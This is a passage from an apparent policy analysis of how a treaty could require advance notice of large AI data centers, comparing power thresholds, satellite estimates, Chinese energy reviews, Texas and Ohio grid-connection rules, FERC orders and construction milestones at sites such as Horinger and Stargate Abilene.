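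The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. That almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. However, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the IT power of each building there at only 79 megawatts. Builders may install much more cooling than their computers need, so a good estimate of cooling capacity can still be a poor guide to IT power.

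Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, estimated at 170 megawatts, that gives a range of 121 to 238 megawatts. The specifications of cooling products allow for errors of up to a factor of two, but where analysts had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Horinger is therefore very probably above a 100-megawatt threshold. If a site's estimate were between about 70 and 140 megawatts, other states would need to ask the host for its figures.

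The method can also fail outright. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but for now a builder could copy it to hide how far a site exceeds the threshold. An agreement would also need a standard procedure for reading the images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read them.

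Chip counts are even less certain. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger. They had to infer the chip models from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after they are sold. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had revised its view of which chips were inside. Its power estimate for Wuhu only fell from 199 to 197 megawatts (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). Smuggling adds to the uncertainty in China. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of the computing capacity smuggled into the country in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single scheme.

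Satellite images can also show whether a building is running. One image of Horinger shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans have coloured ghosting, which means they were turning while the satellite took the picture.

All this evidence comes late. Horinger's Building 5 still had no cooling equipment in June 2025 but was running by August 2026. Images of cooling equipment can therefore confirm or contradict an advance notice, but they can't replace it.

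### Computing per megawatt

Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 on 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). That is about 1,240 per megawatt, or 2.6 times Horinger's ratio. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has a similar ratio to Abilene's, about 1,180 per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's figures of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts.

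Under a threshold of 100 megawatts of IT power, a state could therefore have almost 48,000 H100-equivalents at a site like Horinger without giving notice, or almost 124,000 at a site like Abilene. A site with Horinger's mix of chips would need 260 megawatts to match the larger figure. A country could have many such sites.

Separate thresholds for the two countries would not solve the problem, because Chinese data centers don't all use Chinese chips. Epoch AI now thinks Wuhu contains about 84,000 of NVIDIA's H20s, a model made for the Chinese market, and smugglers bring better chips into the country. A Chinese site full of smuggled NVIDIA B200s could have about as much computing power per megawatt as Abilene, and its cooling towers would look the same as Huawei's.

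### Lowering the threshold as chips improve

Google's Omaha campus shows how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date. Epoch AI lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each of the campus's five buildings, two of which Google has yet to build.

| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents on 79 megawatts | At the same density on 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 51,000 |
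| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 61,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 141,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 385,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 508,000 |

The amount of computing that fits under a 100-megawatt threshold almost tripled between the first building and the third. By mid-2028 it would be ten times the 2024 amount.

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The growth rates of the single-site records for computing capacity and power imply a similar gain in computing per megawatt, about 43% a year. To keep the same amount of computing under the threshold, an agreement would have to lower it each year:

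threshold after *n* years = 100 megawatts ÷ 1.4ⁿ

The threshold would then fall to 71 megawatts after one year, 51 after two and 36 after three. After about seven years it would reach 10 megawatts, roughly the size below which satellite images are not much help. A power threshold that starts at 100 megawatts would therefore be useful for perhaps five to seven years.

The reduction should be automatic, because if every revision needs everyone's consent, a state that prefers the old number can keep it by withholding consent. The threshold for a site should also be the one for the year it is due to open. Suppose the threshold is 100 megawatts in 2027, and a builder breaks ground that year on an 80-megawatt site that will open in 2029. By then the threshold will be 51 megawatts, so the builder should have to give notice at the start. Sites already running when the threshold drops below their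 size could go on a list, since it is too late for advance notice.

A fixed rate of 40% would still be only a default. Computing per megawatt in Google's buildings grew by almost 60% a year between 2024 and 2026, while Huawei's next building at Horinger may be less efficient than its current ones. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to add about 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 megawatts, or only 270 per megawatt. It assumes that Huawei will install its Ascend 950DT there, which has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, compared with about three-quarters for the Ascend 910C that Huawei mostly uses at Horinger now. If the projections for both countries are right, 100 megawatts in early 2028 will power 27,000 H100-equivalents in the new Horinger building and 385,000 in the new Omaha one, a ratio of 14 to 1. Epoch AI also expects NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from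 nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028.

If the parties lowered the threshold to keep up with the best American chips, China would have to report sites with very little computing. It could reasonably ask for a higher threshold at sites that use only Huawei chips. But then someone would have to check the chips, and the main advantage of counting megawatts is that no one has to.

### What the 100 megawatts refers to

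Horinger's IT power is 42 megawatts with Building 1 (June 2025), rising to 87 with Building 4 (May 2026), 170 with Building 5 (August 2026), 216 with Building 2 (December 2026) and 351 with Building 6 (February 2028). The dates are when each building opened or should open, and the power figures count only racks that have servers in them. Epoch AI estimates how much IT power the cooling could support, which is 286 megawatts for the first four buildings to open, and multiplies it by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area. Huawei's own share could be higher or lower.

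The date on which Horinger crosses a 100-megawatt threshold depends heavily on the definition.

| What counts toward the threshold | When Horinger crosses it | Compared with the first chips in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power of the whole planned campus | Before land clearing in October 2023 | At least 20 months before |
| Facility power of the buildings in operation | May 2026 | 11 months after |
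| IT power of the buildings in operation if all racks were full | May 2026 | 11 months after |
| IT power of the buildings in operation, filled racks only | August 2026 | 14 months after |
| The same, but for each building separately | February 2028 | 32 months after |

In May 2026 the two open buildings had 87 megawatts of IT power. With Epoch AI's usual overhead ratios of 1.2 to 1.4, their facility power was 104 to 122 megawatts. With full racks, the IT power alone would have been about 114 megawatts. The campus was therefore already over the threshold if the rule counted facility power or IT power with full racks, but under it if the rule counted only the IT power in place. A rule based on average consumption would apply to the campus even later, because Epoch AI finds that data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity.

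Only the planned total gives any warning before the first chips run. The row assumes that Huawei's plan in 2023 was roughly what Epoch AI projects today, which seems likely because workers started clearing land for all three zones of the campus on the same day. But planned totals can be unrealistic. One unconfirmed report says Horinger will grow to 50 buildings. A sensible rule would count only the buildings that the authorities have approved and require a new notice when they approve more.

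If the agreement covered only the first phase, Huawei could have reported nothing, because Building 1 has only 42 megawatts. If each building counted separately, Huawei could open four, totalling 216 megawatts, before the fifth crossed the threshold. Counting by zone would also exempt the West zone in December, when its two buildings will have only 88 megawatts. The definition in Epoch AI's tracker would work as an aggregation rule, since it treats buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart.

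Contracted power, the amount the utility has agreed to supply, is known earlier than installed power and is documented. But it covers cooling as well as computers, and builders tend to ask for more than they will use. A contract that allowed for full racks in all five buildings would be for roughly 550 to 650 megawatts, far above the 351 megawatts Epoch AI expects the computers to need.

The best definition for the threshold is probably IT power at full approved build-out, with every rack counted as full. It gives the earliest warning and is the closest to what can later be confirmed from the cooling equipment. It also stops a builder from staying under the threshold, at 95 megawatts for example, by leaving some racks empty until after the opening.

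### False alarms from ordinary servers

A 100-megawatt threshold treats 10,000 racks of ordinary servers, at about 10 kilowatts each, the same as 1,000 racks of AI chips.

The three-storey halls in Horinger's North zone look nearly identical to those in the South and West zones but have far fewer cooling towers. In an image from August 2026, one roof in the North has three towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye conclude that these halls are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and leave them out of their estimate.

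They could do this because they compared cooling with building size. A notice could allow the same comparison if it had to state the number of racks as well as the megawatts. Other states could then give less attention to a site with 10 kilowatts per rack. Those states still shouldn't ignore it, because Huawei could convert an existing North zone hall by adding cooling towers, power and new servers.

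False alarms would be manageable at a threshold of 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 99 sites, using a cutoff of roughly 100 megawatts at full build-out for American sites and a lower one abroad. A 100-megawatt threshold would also cover large ordinary data centers and AI sites that Epoch AI hasn't found. But a threshold closer to 10 megawatts would cover hundreds of ordinary sites, and the power per rack would matter much more.

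### What Chinese authorities know before construction

Chinese builders already have to report their planned energy use before they start work. National measures in force since September 1, 2025 bar construction until a project has passed an energy review, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). UNEP's *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission* shows that the measures also apply to expansions and renovations.

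The Inner Mongolia Development and Reform Commission's *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) sorts projects by annual energy use, measured in tonnes of coal with the same energy content. County authorities review projects from 1,000 tonnes, city authorities from 5,000 and the regional government from 10,000. By China's standard conversion, one megawatt used all year equals about 1,077 tonnes, so the regional government reviews every project that will use more than about 9 megawatts on average. In certain priority sectors, national planners take over the review at 500,000 tonnes. That threshold can also count the coal burned to generate the electricity, in which case it equals roughly 190 megawatts of average use.

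Several of these rules would suit an international agreement. Builders may not split a project to avoid review, and if they do, the authority cancels the approval. They must apply again if the location, the scale or the main equipment changes. Inspectors check each phase before it opens. An approval lapses if construction hasn't begun within two years, and the same rule in an agreement would remove abandoned projects from the list of notices.

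Huawei cleared the land at Horinger in 2023, under an earlier version of the rules. For a similar project today, the government would have the planned energy use on file before ground-breaking. If it gave other states the figure within 60 days, and construction again took 20 months, they would have about a year and a half of warning.

Much less is public about Horinger. The regional rules put reviews on an online platform, but no published review for the campus is known. Yan (2026), in *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*, reports that all of Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity in August 2026, equivalent to about 367,000 H100s if measured in 16-bit arithmetic or half as many if measured in 8-bit. A local government announced in September 2026 that the builder had filed completion papers for Horinger's Building 2, about three months before Epoch AI expects the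 building to open.

Substations are better documented in public records. Envision's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2025), an environmental report on the substation for an AI campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, gives the exact coordinates. The report is dated December 2025, and Epoch AI lists an Envision data center in the city as running from November 2026. Huawei Cloud's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2024) is a similar report on a substation at one of its data centers in the southern province of Guizhou. Chinese authorities publish the locations of such sites, so China could hardly claim that they are too sensitive to share with other governments.

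Chinese officials also influence where large data centers go. The Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) steers data centers with 3,000 or more standard racks into a cluster that includes Horinger. A standard rack in China is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is in effect 7.5 megawatts. The national plan, the Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, discourages new large data centers in cities where less than half of the rack space is in use. To apply that rule, officials need to know how many racks are empty, which they can't learn from satellite images.

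The energy review has a serious gap for projects that involve state secrets. They don't need a separate review, and they don't have to file the short energy declaration that other exempt projects submit. A military data center could therefore be missing from the files that China would draw on for a notice, however much power it used.

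## Texas and the use of grid connection requests

In China, officials must review and approve a project's expected energy use before it is built. The closest American equivalent is the request to connect to the grid, which is often the earliest official record of a project. A government could share this request with other states long before construction begins.

But requests cost little to file, and many never result in a connection. In August 2026, requests for large new connections to the main Texas grid totaled an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests*). That is five and a half times the grid's 2024 peak demand of 86 gigawatts (Senate Research Center, 2025, *Bill Analysis*), and more than 15 times what Epoch AI expects all AI data centers in the United States to need by late 2027.

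### From application to power

The order varies a little between utilities, but a large project usually goes through these steps:

1. The builder applies, giving the location, the power it wants and the date.
2. Engineers study what the utility would have to add to its lines and substations.
3. The builder puts up a deposit or a guarantee, so that other customers don't pay for the new equipment if the project collapses.
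4. The builder and the utility sign an agreement that fixes the capacity, the schedule and the charges.
5. The grid operator approves the switch-on, which engineers call *energization*, and the site starts drawing power, usually a little at first.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, publishes totals for the later steps. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) separates projects with approved planning studies, those with approval to energize, and those in operation. It counts operating projects by the most power each site has drawn. A data center approved for 500 megawatts might therefore count as 100 megawatts if it has filled only its first hall.

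### Senate Bill 6

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly to make its forecasts of electricity demand more credible. The law applies to any new or expanded connection that would bring the total load at a single site above 75 megawatts. A builder who connects 60 megawatts and later asks for another 20 at the same site therefore becomes subject to the law with the second request. The Public Utility Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, can lower the threshold.

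A builder above the threshold has to pay a flat study fee of at least $100,000, and a further fee if it later asks for more capacity. It must show that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest that the commission accepts. It must also make a financial commitment toward any new transmission equipment. Once connected, it has to describe its backup generators to the utility, which passes the information to ERCOT. Inspectors could use that information to check the megawatts stated in a notice, though it would arrive too late to give warning.

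The law also requires a builder requesting a grid connection to disclose whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar" request elsewhere in Texas, if approval of the other request would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The builder may leave out or anonymise commercially sensitive details.

Developers often apply for grid connections at several locations, then choose partly by how soon and how cheaply each can get power, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 reforms interconnection and co-location rules for data centers*. This makes sense because a developer can't know how long the wait will be at a location until engineers have studied it, and an extra application costs very little compared with a year's delay. But each application is for the project's full capacity, so a forecaster who adds them up counts the same data center two or three times.

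Texas law requires developers to disclose similar grid connection requests only if those requests are also in Texas. An earlier version of the bill, King's *S.B. No. 6*, would have covered requests "inside or outside this state". Under the law as passed, a developer choosing between Texas and Ohio does not have to disclose the Ohio request. The same gap between countries would lead two governments to give notice of the same data center. An agreement could prevent this by giving each project a reference number that the builder must quote in every application, in any country. The number should belong to the parent company, because a developer could otherwise file through two subsidiaries and treat them as separate customers.

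The law's confidentiality rules are a bigger obstacle. The law requires the commission to bar utilities from sharing a builder's disclosure about similar requests with anyone except the commission and ERCOT. Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains from utilities under the law is confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Neither provision makes an exception for the federal government, which would have to send the notice to other states.

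### The rules in late 2026

The commission had to write detailed rules to implement the law, and its first proposal, in March 2026, was strict. It included a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt. A builder who withdrew would also have lost 80% of any security left after the utility had covered its costs, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas issues proposed rules for large load interconnections*.

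On September 18 the commission adopted a milder version with longer deadlines and without the non-refundable fee (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The study fee is now a flat $100,000, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). The proposed fee for a one-gigawatt campus would have been $50 million, 500 times as much.

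The adopted rule also lets a builder fall 24 months behind schedule before the utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then takes what the builder owes from the security and returns the rest. A data center due to open in June 2028 could still be unbuilt in June 2030 without anyone having to correct the record. A treaty notice based on that record would also be out of date, so an agreement should require an update whenever the start date moves by more than, say, six months.

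In June 2026 the commission approved a plan for ERCOT to study connection requests from projects of 75 megawatts or more in groups instead of one at a time, beginning with a group called Batch Zero. According to Utility Dive, applications for the next group were to open in the summer of 2027, and the transmission plan for Batch Zero was due that fall.

Then, on August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero. Abbott also paused new data center connections. Builders must disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on the community, or risk losing access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to question more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026,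 *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). No published result is known so far.

The audit is evidence against using grid connection applications as a trigger for advance notice. Texas already had the applications on file but still had to ask builders who owned the projects and whether they could pay for them. A foreign government that received copies would know even less, because it couldn't threaten to withhold electricity.

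### How much of the queue gets built

The Texas queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By May 2026 it had reached about 439 gigawatts, around 87% of it for data centers, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a compilation of ERCOT's slides. By March 2026, ERCOT had approved about 9.0 gigawatts to energize and had observed 3.9 gigawatts in operation, equal to less than 1% of the May queue.

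That comparison is unfair to the builders, since most of the requests are recent and the projects are not yet due to be running. According to Henry's *Large Load Update*, most projects in the queue in the fall of 2025 aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028. Comparing what runs today with an older queue is fairer. By lli-radar's growth figure, the queue in 2022 was about 38 gigawatts, and the 3.9 gigawatts now in operation are about a tenth of that. The true completion rate could be higher, because some projects from 2022 may still be under construction, or lower, because some of the sites now running probably applied later. One in five would be a fairly generous estimate for Texas.

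Some grid connection requests were never serious. When Texas regulators were close to approving the batch process, a company could still join the queue by filling in an information form. In ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, Matthew Boms of the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, an industry group, describes speculators who take a place in the queue without doing the work needed to finance and build anything. Henry reports that 80 of the projects in the fall of 2025 were each for more than a gigawatt. Epoch AI's tracker lists only 86 AI data centers of any size worldwide.

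### AEP Ohio before and after its tariff

The queue of connection requests at AEP Ohio, Ohio's largest utility, shrank when requests became expensive. In the summer of 2025 the utility was refusing new data centers because 50 customers had already asked for 30 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. That July the state regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered it to write a special data center *tariff*, a published set of prices and conditions.

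The tariff applies to data centers above 25 megawatts. They sign 12-year contracts with steep exit penalties and pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, according to Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio’s Competitive Edge* (2026). A customer that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays a demand charge for 85. To stay in the queue, a customer had to pay a nonrefundable fee for a study, according to slides by the parent company, AEP (2025). It could sign a contract only after the study was complete.

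On February 12, 2026, AEP Ohio told the regulator that customers had signed agreements for 5,642 megawatts, or 19% of the 30 gigawatts in its queue before the tariff, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Press reports often put the queue after the tariff at 13 gigawatts, but that figure was an intermediate forecast and is out of date. Ohio manufacturers complained that it was still at least 3.3 gigawatts too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*.

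AEP Ohio says this proves it has separated serious builders from "tire kickers". The Buckeye Institute, a think tank that opposes the tariff, fears the tariff will drive real projects to other states. Both are probably right to some extent. Which effect is larger matters little for advance notice, because a project that leaves Ohio for Indiana will have to apply for power there.

Even signed agreements cover far more capacity than has been built. AEP Ohio has signed agreements for nearly 18 gigawatts, including contracts from before the tariff. The Buckeye Institute puts Ohio's current data center demand at about 600 megawatts and, also based on signed agreements, expects at most 3.7 gigawatts by 2030. These figures are hard to reconcile, perhaps because they use contracts from different dates, but an agreement for 500 megawatts doesn't mean that 500 megawatts of chips will soon be running.

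### What 100 notices would be worth

Suppose a treaty required notice of every application, developers filed two applications for each project, and one application in five led to a data center. If a foreign government received 100 notices, they would cover 50 projects, 20 of which would become data centers. Of the other 80 notices, 20 would be for the rejected alternatives for those data centers, and 60 would be for the 30 projects that never went ahead. If the notices showed which applications were for the same project, the government could reduce the list to 50 projects, 40% of which would go ahead.

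The paperwork would be manageable, since reviewing the roughly 400 data centers in the Texas audit at half a day each would take one official about 200 working days. A more serious danger is that a rival government might take the total at face value. The 100 notices, at 200 megawatts each, would add up to 20 gigawatts, even if the builders delivered only 4. The rival might then speed up its own construction, which would defeat the purpose of an agreement on AI.

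Waiting for a deposit or a signed agreement removes many of the false alarms but delays the notice. Assume that 45 of the 100 applications reach a deposit and 25 reach a signed agreement, and that both groups include all 20 future data centers. On the same scale, AEP Ohio's successive figures of 30, 13 and 5.6 gigawatts would be 100, 43 and 19. Assume also that builders apply 30 months before the first chips run, pay the deposit at 24 months and sign at 18. If the builder and then its government each take 60 days to report, other states lose another four months of notice.

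| Event that triggers notice | Notices | Data centers later built | Share that come true | Warning for other states | Warning lost compared with application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 100 | 20 | 20% | 26 months | None |
| Deposit | 45 | 20 | 44% | 20 months | 6 months |
| Signed agreement | 25 | 20 | 80% | 14 months | 12 months |

On these numbers, waiting for the deposit removes 55 of the 80 false alarms but shortens the advance notice by six months. Waiting for the signed agreement removes another 20 and shortens the notice by six more months. That leaves fourteen months, which is enough time to ask questions and negotiate access for inspectors, so the agreement would be a reasonable choice if schedules were this regular.

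The deposit is a good trigger only if the builder can lose it. Ohio's study fee was non-refundable. In Texas, a builder whose project stalls gets back whatever remains of its security after paying its bills, so its main cost is having the money tied up. If 80 of the 100 applicants were willing to accept that, only a quarter of the notices would be followed by a data center, and other states would have lost six months of warning for almost no benefit. A treaty that makes "a deposit" the trigger should specify how much of it the builder loses by withdrawing.

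Signed agreements, on the other hand, may come late. Under the Texas timetable before the audit, ERCOT would have published its transmission plan in fall 2027. A builder who waited for the plan before signing and wanted power in the second quarter of 2028 would have signed roughly six to nine months before start-up. Reporting would have taken four months, leaving other states two to five months' notice. That builder would probably have started construction long before signing, so the treaty should also require notice at a construction milestone, if that comes first.

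A state could also abuse a rule based on applications by hiding one important data center among notices of imaginary ones. In Texas, 100 decoy applications would cost $10 million in study fees, plus the cost of getting a legal hold on the land. That is very little compared with the $32 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene. Decoys would cost far more if each required a 12-year contract with an 85% minimum charge, at least if the state doesn't own the utility.

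Grid connection applications could still be useful as totals. Once a year, each government could tell the others how many large applications it had received, for how many megawatts and in which regions, and what share of earlier applications had led to completed data centers. Other states would see a construction boom coming without getting a list of sites that mostly won't be built. Notices for individual sites would follow later. Neither the totals nor the notices would cover a data center that generates its own electricity and never applies for a grid connection.

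### The federal orders of June 2026

The United States has no national list of connection requests, but the federal government has begun to standardise how grid operators handle them. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to consider common rules for loads above 20 megawatts. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or revise its existing rules for large loads (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). This was quicker than writing a national rule and harder to challenge in court.

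The orders raised the threshold to 50 megawatts of peak demand at a single site connected at more than 69 kilovolts, though each operator may propose another definition. The American thresholds apply to the power a site draws from the grid, which is close to facility power. With an overhead ratio of 1.2, they correspond to the following amounts of computing.

| Rule | Threshold | If filled with H100s | H100-equivalents at Abilene's computing per megawatt |
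|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department proposal | 20 megawatts | 13,000 | 21,000 |
| AEP Ohio tariff | 25 megawatts | 16,000 | 26,000 |
| FERC orders | 50 megawatts | 33,000 | 52,000 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 megawatts | 49,000 | 78,000 |

Any of these thresholds would cover the largest AI data centers, so a treaty could use one that utilities already apply. But FERC's definition excludes *co-located* loads, which connect to a power plant on their own side of the meter. FERC wants separate rules for those, and a treaty that copied only the main definition would not cover them.

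FERC wants operators to finish their studies in 60 to 90 days, set milestones that show a project is ready, and ask for larger financial commitments as the project advances. Faster studies would make a signed agreement a better trigger for notice. If the gap between application and agreement in the earlier example fell from 12 months to 4, other states would have 22 months of warning instead of 14. Builders who expected a shorter wait could apply later, which would reduce that gain.

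Wilson and Li estimate that the six operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. The orders don't apply to ERCOT, which has the enormous queue, or to much of the Southeast and Northwest, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). The operators had until August 17 to reply, unless FERC gave them more time, and Bracewell expected rounds of comments and protests to follow. No FERC ruling on the replies is known as of early December.

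The operators started from different positions. The Southwest Power Pool, on the central plains, already had a process for large loads that FERC had approved earlier in the year. New York's operator expected to file new rules by December 2026, and rules for co-located loads in 2027. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, had set no filing date, although data center capacity in its region had grown by 43% a year since 2020. In California, local transmission companies manage connection requests for large loads, so the grid operator doesn't.

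To give notice based on these records, the federal government would have to collect them from regional operators, ERCOT and many separate utilities, each with its own definitions and confidentiality rules. It would be simpler for a federal law to require the builder to send the government a summary of its signed power agreement, with the megawatts, location, start date and parent company. The confidentiality rules in Senate Bill 6 would be less of an obstacle, because they restrict what utilities and ERCOT may disclose, not what a builder may report about its own project.

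## Stargate Abilene and the choice of a construction milestone

Most connection requests in Texas never result in a project, so it may be better to require notice only when construction starts. Stargate Abilene, also in Texas, shows roughly how much warning such a rule would give. Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Satellite images, state filings and company announcements give dates for nearly every step.

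### Abilene from the first substation to the last building

The campus occupies part of a 1,000-acre site owned by another company, Lancium. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood says the builders chose Abilene for its surplus wind power. DC Byte's *Abilene Clean Campus (Stargate Site 1)* dates the first announcement, under the name Project Ludicrous, to July 2024. Crusoe started building the second phase in March 2025, adding six buildings to the first two, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. The campus's investors moved on to that phase in May, according to Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* (2025). Most of the other dates below come from Epoch AI, and several of those are estimates.

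The last column gives the lead time each event would have provided if it had triggered notice. For the first phase, lead time is counted to late June 2025, because Oracle began delivering chips that month. Building 1 was fully running three months later. The second-phase figures assume that chips also began arriving three months before Buildings 3 and 4 were fully running.

| Date | Event | IT power running | Months before the first chips of that phase |
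|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First substation built | None | 30 to 42 |
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 | None | 13 |
| July 2024 | First public announcement | None | About 11 |
| January 2025 | President Trump announces Stargate | None | About 5 |
| March 2025 | Construction of Buildings 3 to 8 starts | None | About 11 (second phase) |
| May 2025 | Planned completion of Building 1, before fitting out | None | About 1 |
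| May 2025 | Investors enter the second phase | None | About 9 (second phase) |
| June 2025 | First power and first chips | A little | 0 |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 fully running | 103 MW | |
| December 24, 2025 | Building 2 | 206 MW | |
| May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 | 412 MW | |
| September 10, 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 | 618 MW | |
| November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 | 824 MW | |

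A rule based on ground-breaking would have given 13 months' notice. If the builder and then its government had each taken 60 days to report, other states would have had nine months. With the same delays, a rule based on the Stargate announcement would have left them about one month, and one based on first power would have left no time. The substation came far earlier than anything else in the table, but in 2022 nobody could have told from it that OpenAI would run its models there.

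A notice in June 2024 would also have had to state a size. The two buildings then under construction account for 206 megawatts of IT power, a quarter of what the campus has now. The full plan would have been a better guide to the campus's eventual size, since DC Byte reports that the builders first planned ten buildings, and they eventually built eight.

### Build times at other campuses

Construction at Abilene was fairly quick. Epoch AI measures build times from the first visible land clearing or construction, which it dates from satellite images or permits. It measures both to the first sign that a building is operating and to the date when the whole campus reaches one gigawatt of facility power.

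Satellite images seldom show when computers start running, so Epoch AI often infers the date. By default, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI moves the date back until the equipment appears.

The rule seems to give dates that are somewhat too early for the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Building 16 as having a roof on September 26, 2025, and running by March 23, 2026, 178 days later. For Buildings 17 and 18, Epoch AI added four months to the usual five because equipment was unfinished. It also used the rule to estimate that the first seven buildings were running by June 23, 2025. Independent confirmation came only on October 17, when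 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were already running. The true build time could therefore be a few months longer than the 16 months in the table below.

Epoch AI also misjudged progress at Abilene from how the site looked. On April 17, 2026, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings were running. Five days later, Oracle put the operating capacity at 200 megawatts, the capacity of two buildings, and Epoch AI corrected its timeline.

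Three other projects were slower. Workers began clearing land for Microsoft's Atlanta site in April 2023 and for its Wisconsin site that July, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Microsoft announced in April 2026 that the Wisconsin site was going live but did not make clear whether it was already running any work, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The slowest project is Meta's Louisiana campus, whose projected dates come from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*.

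| Campus | Land clearing | First operation | Months | One gigawatt of facility power | Months from land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | November 2026 | 29 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | Not on current plans | |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | Not yet | |
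| Hyperion | December 2024 | January 2028 (projection) | 36 | January 2028 (projection) | 36 |

(The first-operation dates are for whole buildings, so Abilene's figure is 16 months here and 13 to the first chips. New Carlisle passes one gigawatt in March 2026 if its overhead ratio is about 1.2, as its air permit implies.)

Epoch AI (2025) reported in November that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less to build. Abilene and New Carlisle both took slightly longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction took between just over one year and about 3.6 years across the campuses Epoch AI tracked. xAI has built faster than any of these in Memphis, partly by generating its own power.

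### Seven possible milestones

| Milestone | Who can observe it | Can the builder postpone it on paper? | Do projects stop afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board decision | The company | Easily, by approving one building at a time | Often, if the decision comes before permits |
| Land purchase | The seller and the county records office | Easily, by holding an option | Often |
| Permit application | The authority, usually the public | Only by applying in phases | Fairly often |
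| Financing | Lenders and investors | Easily, by starting with the company's own cash | Less often |
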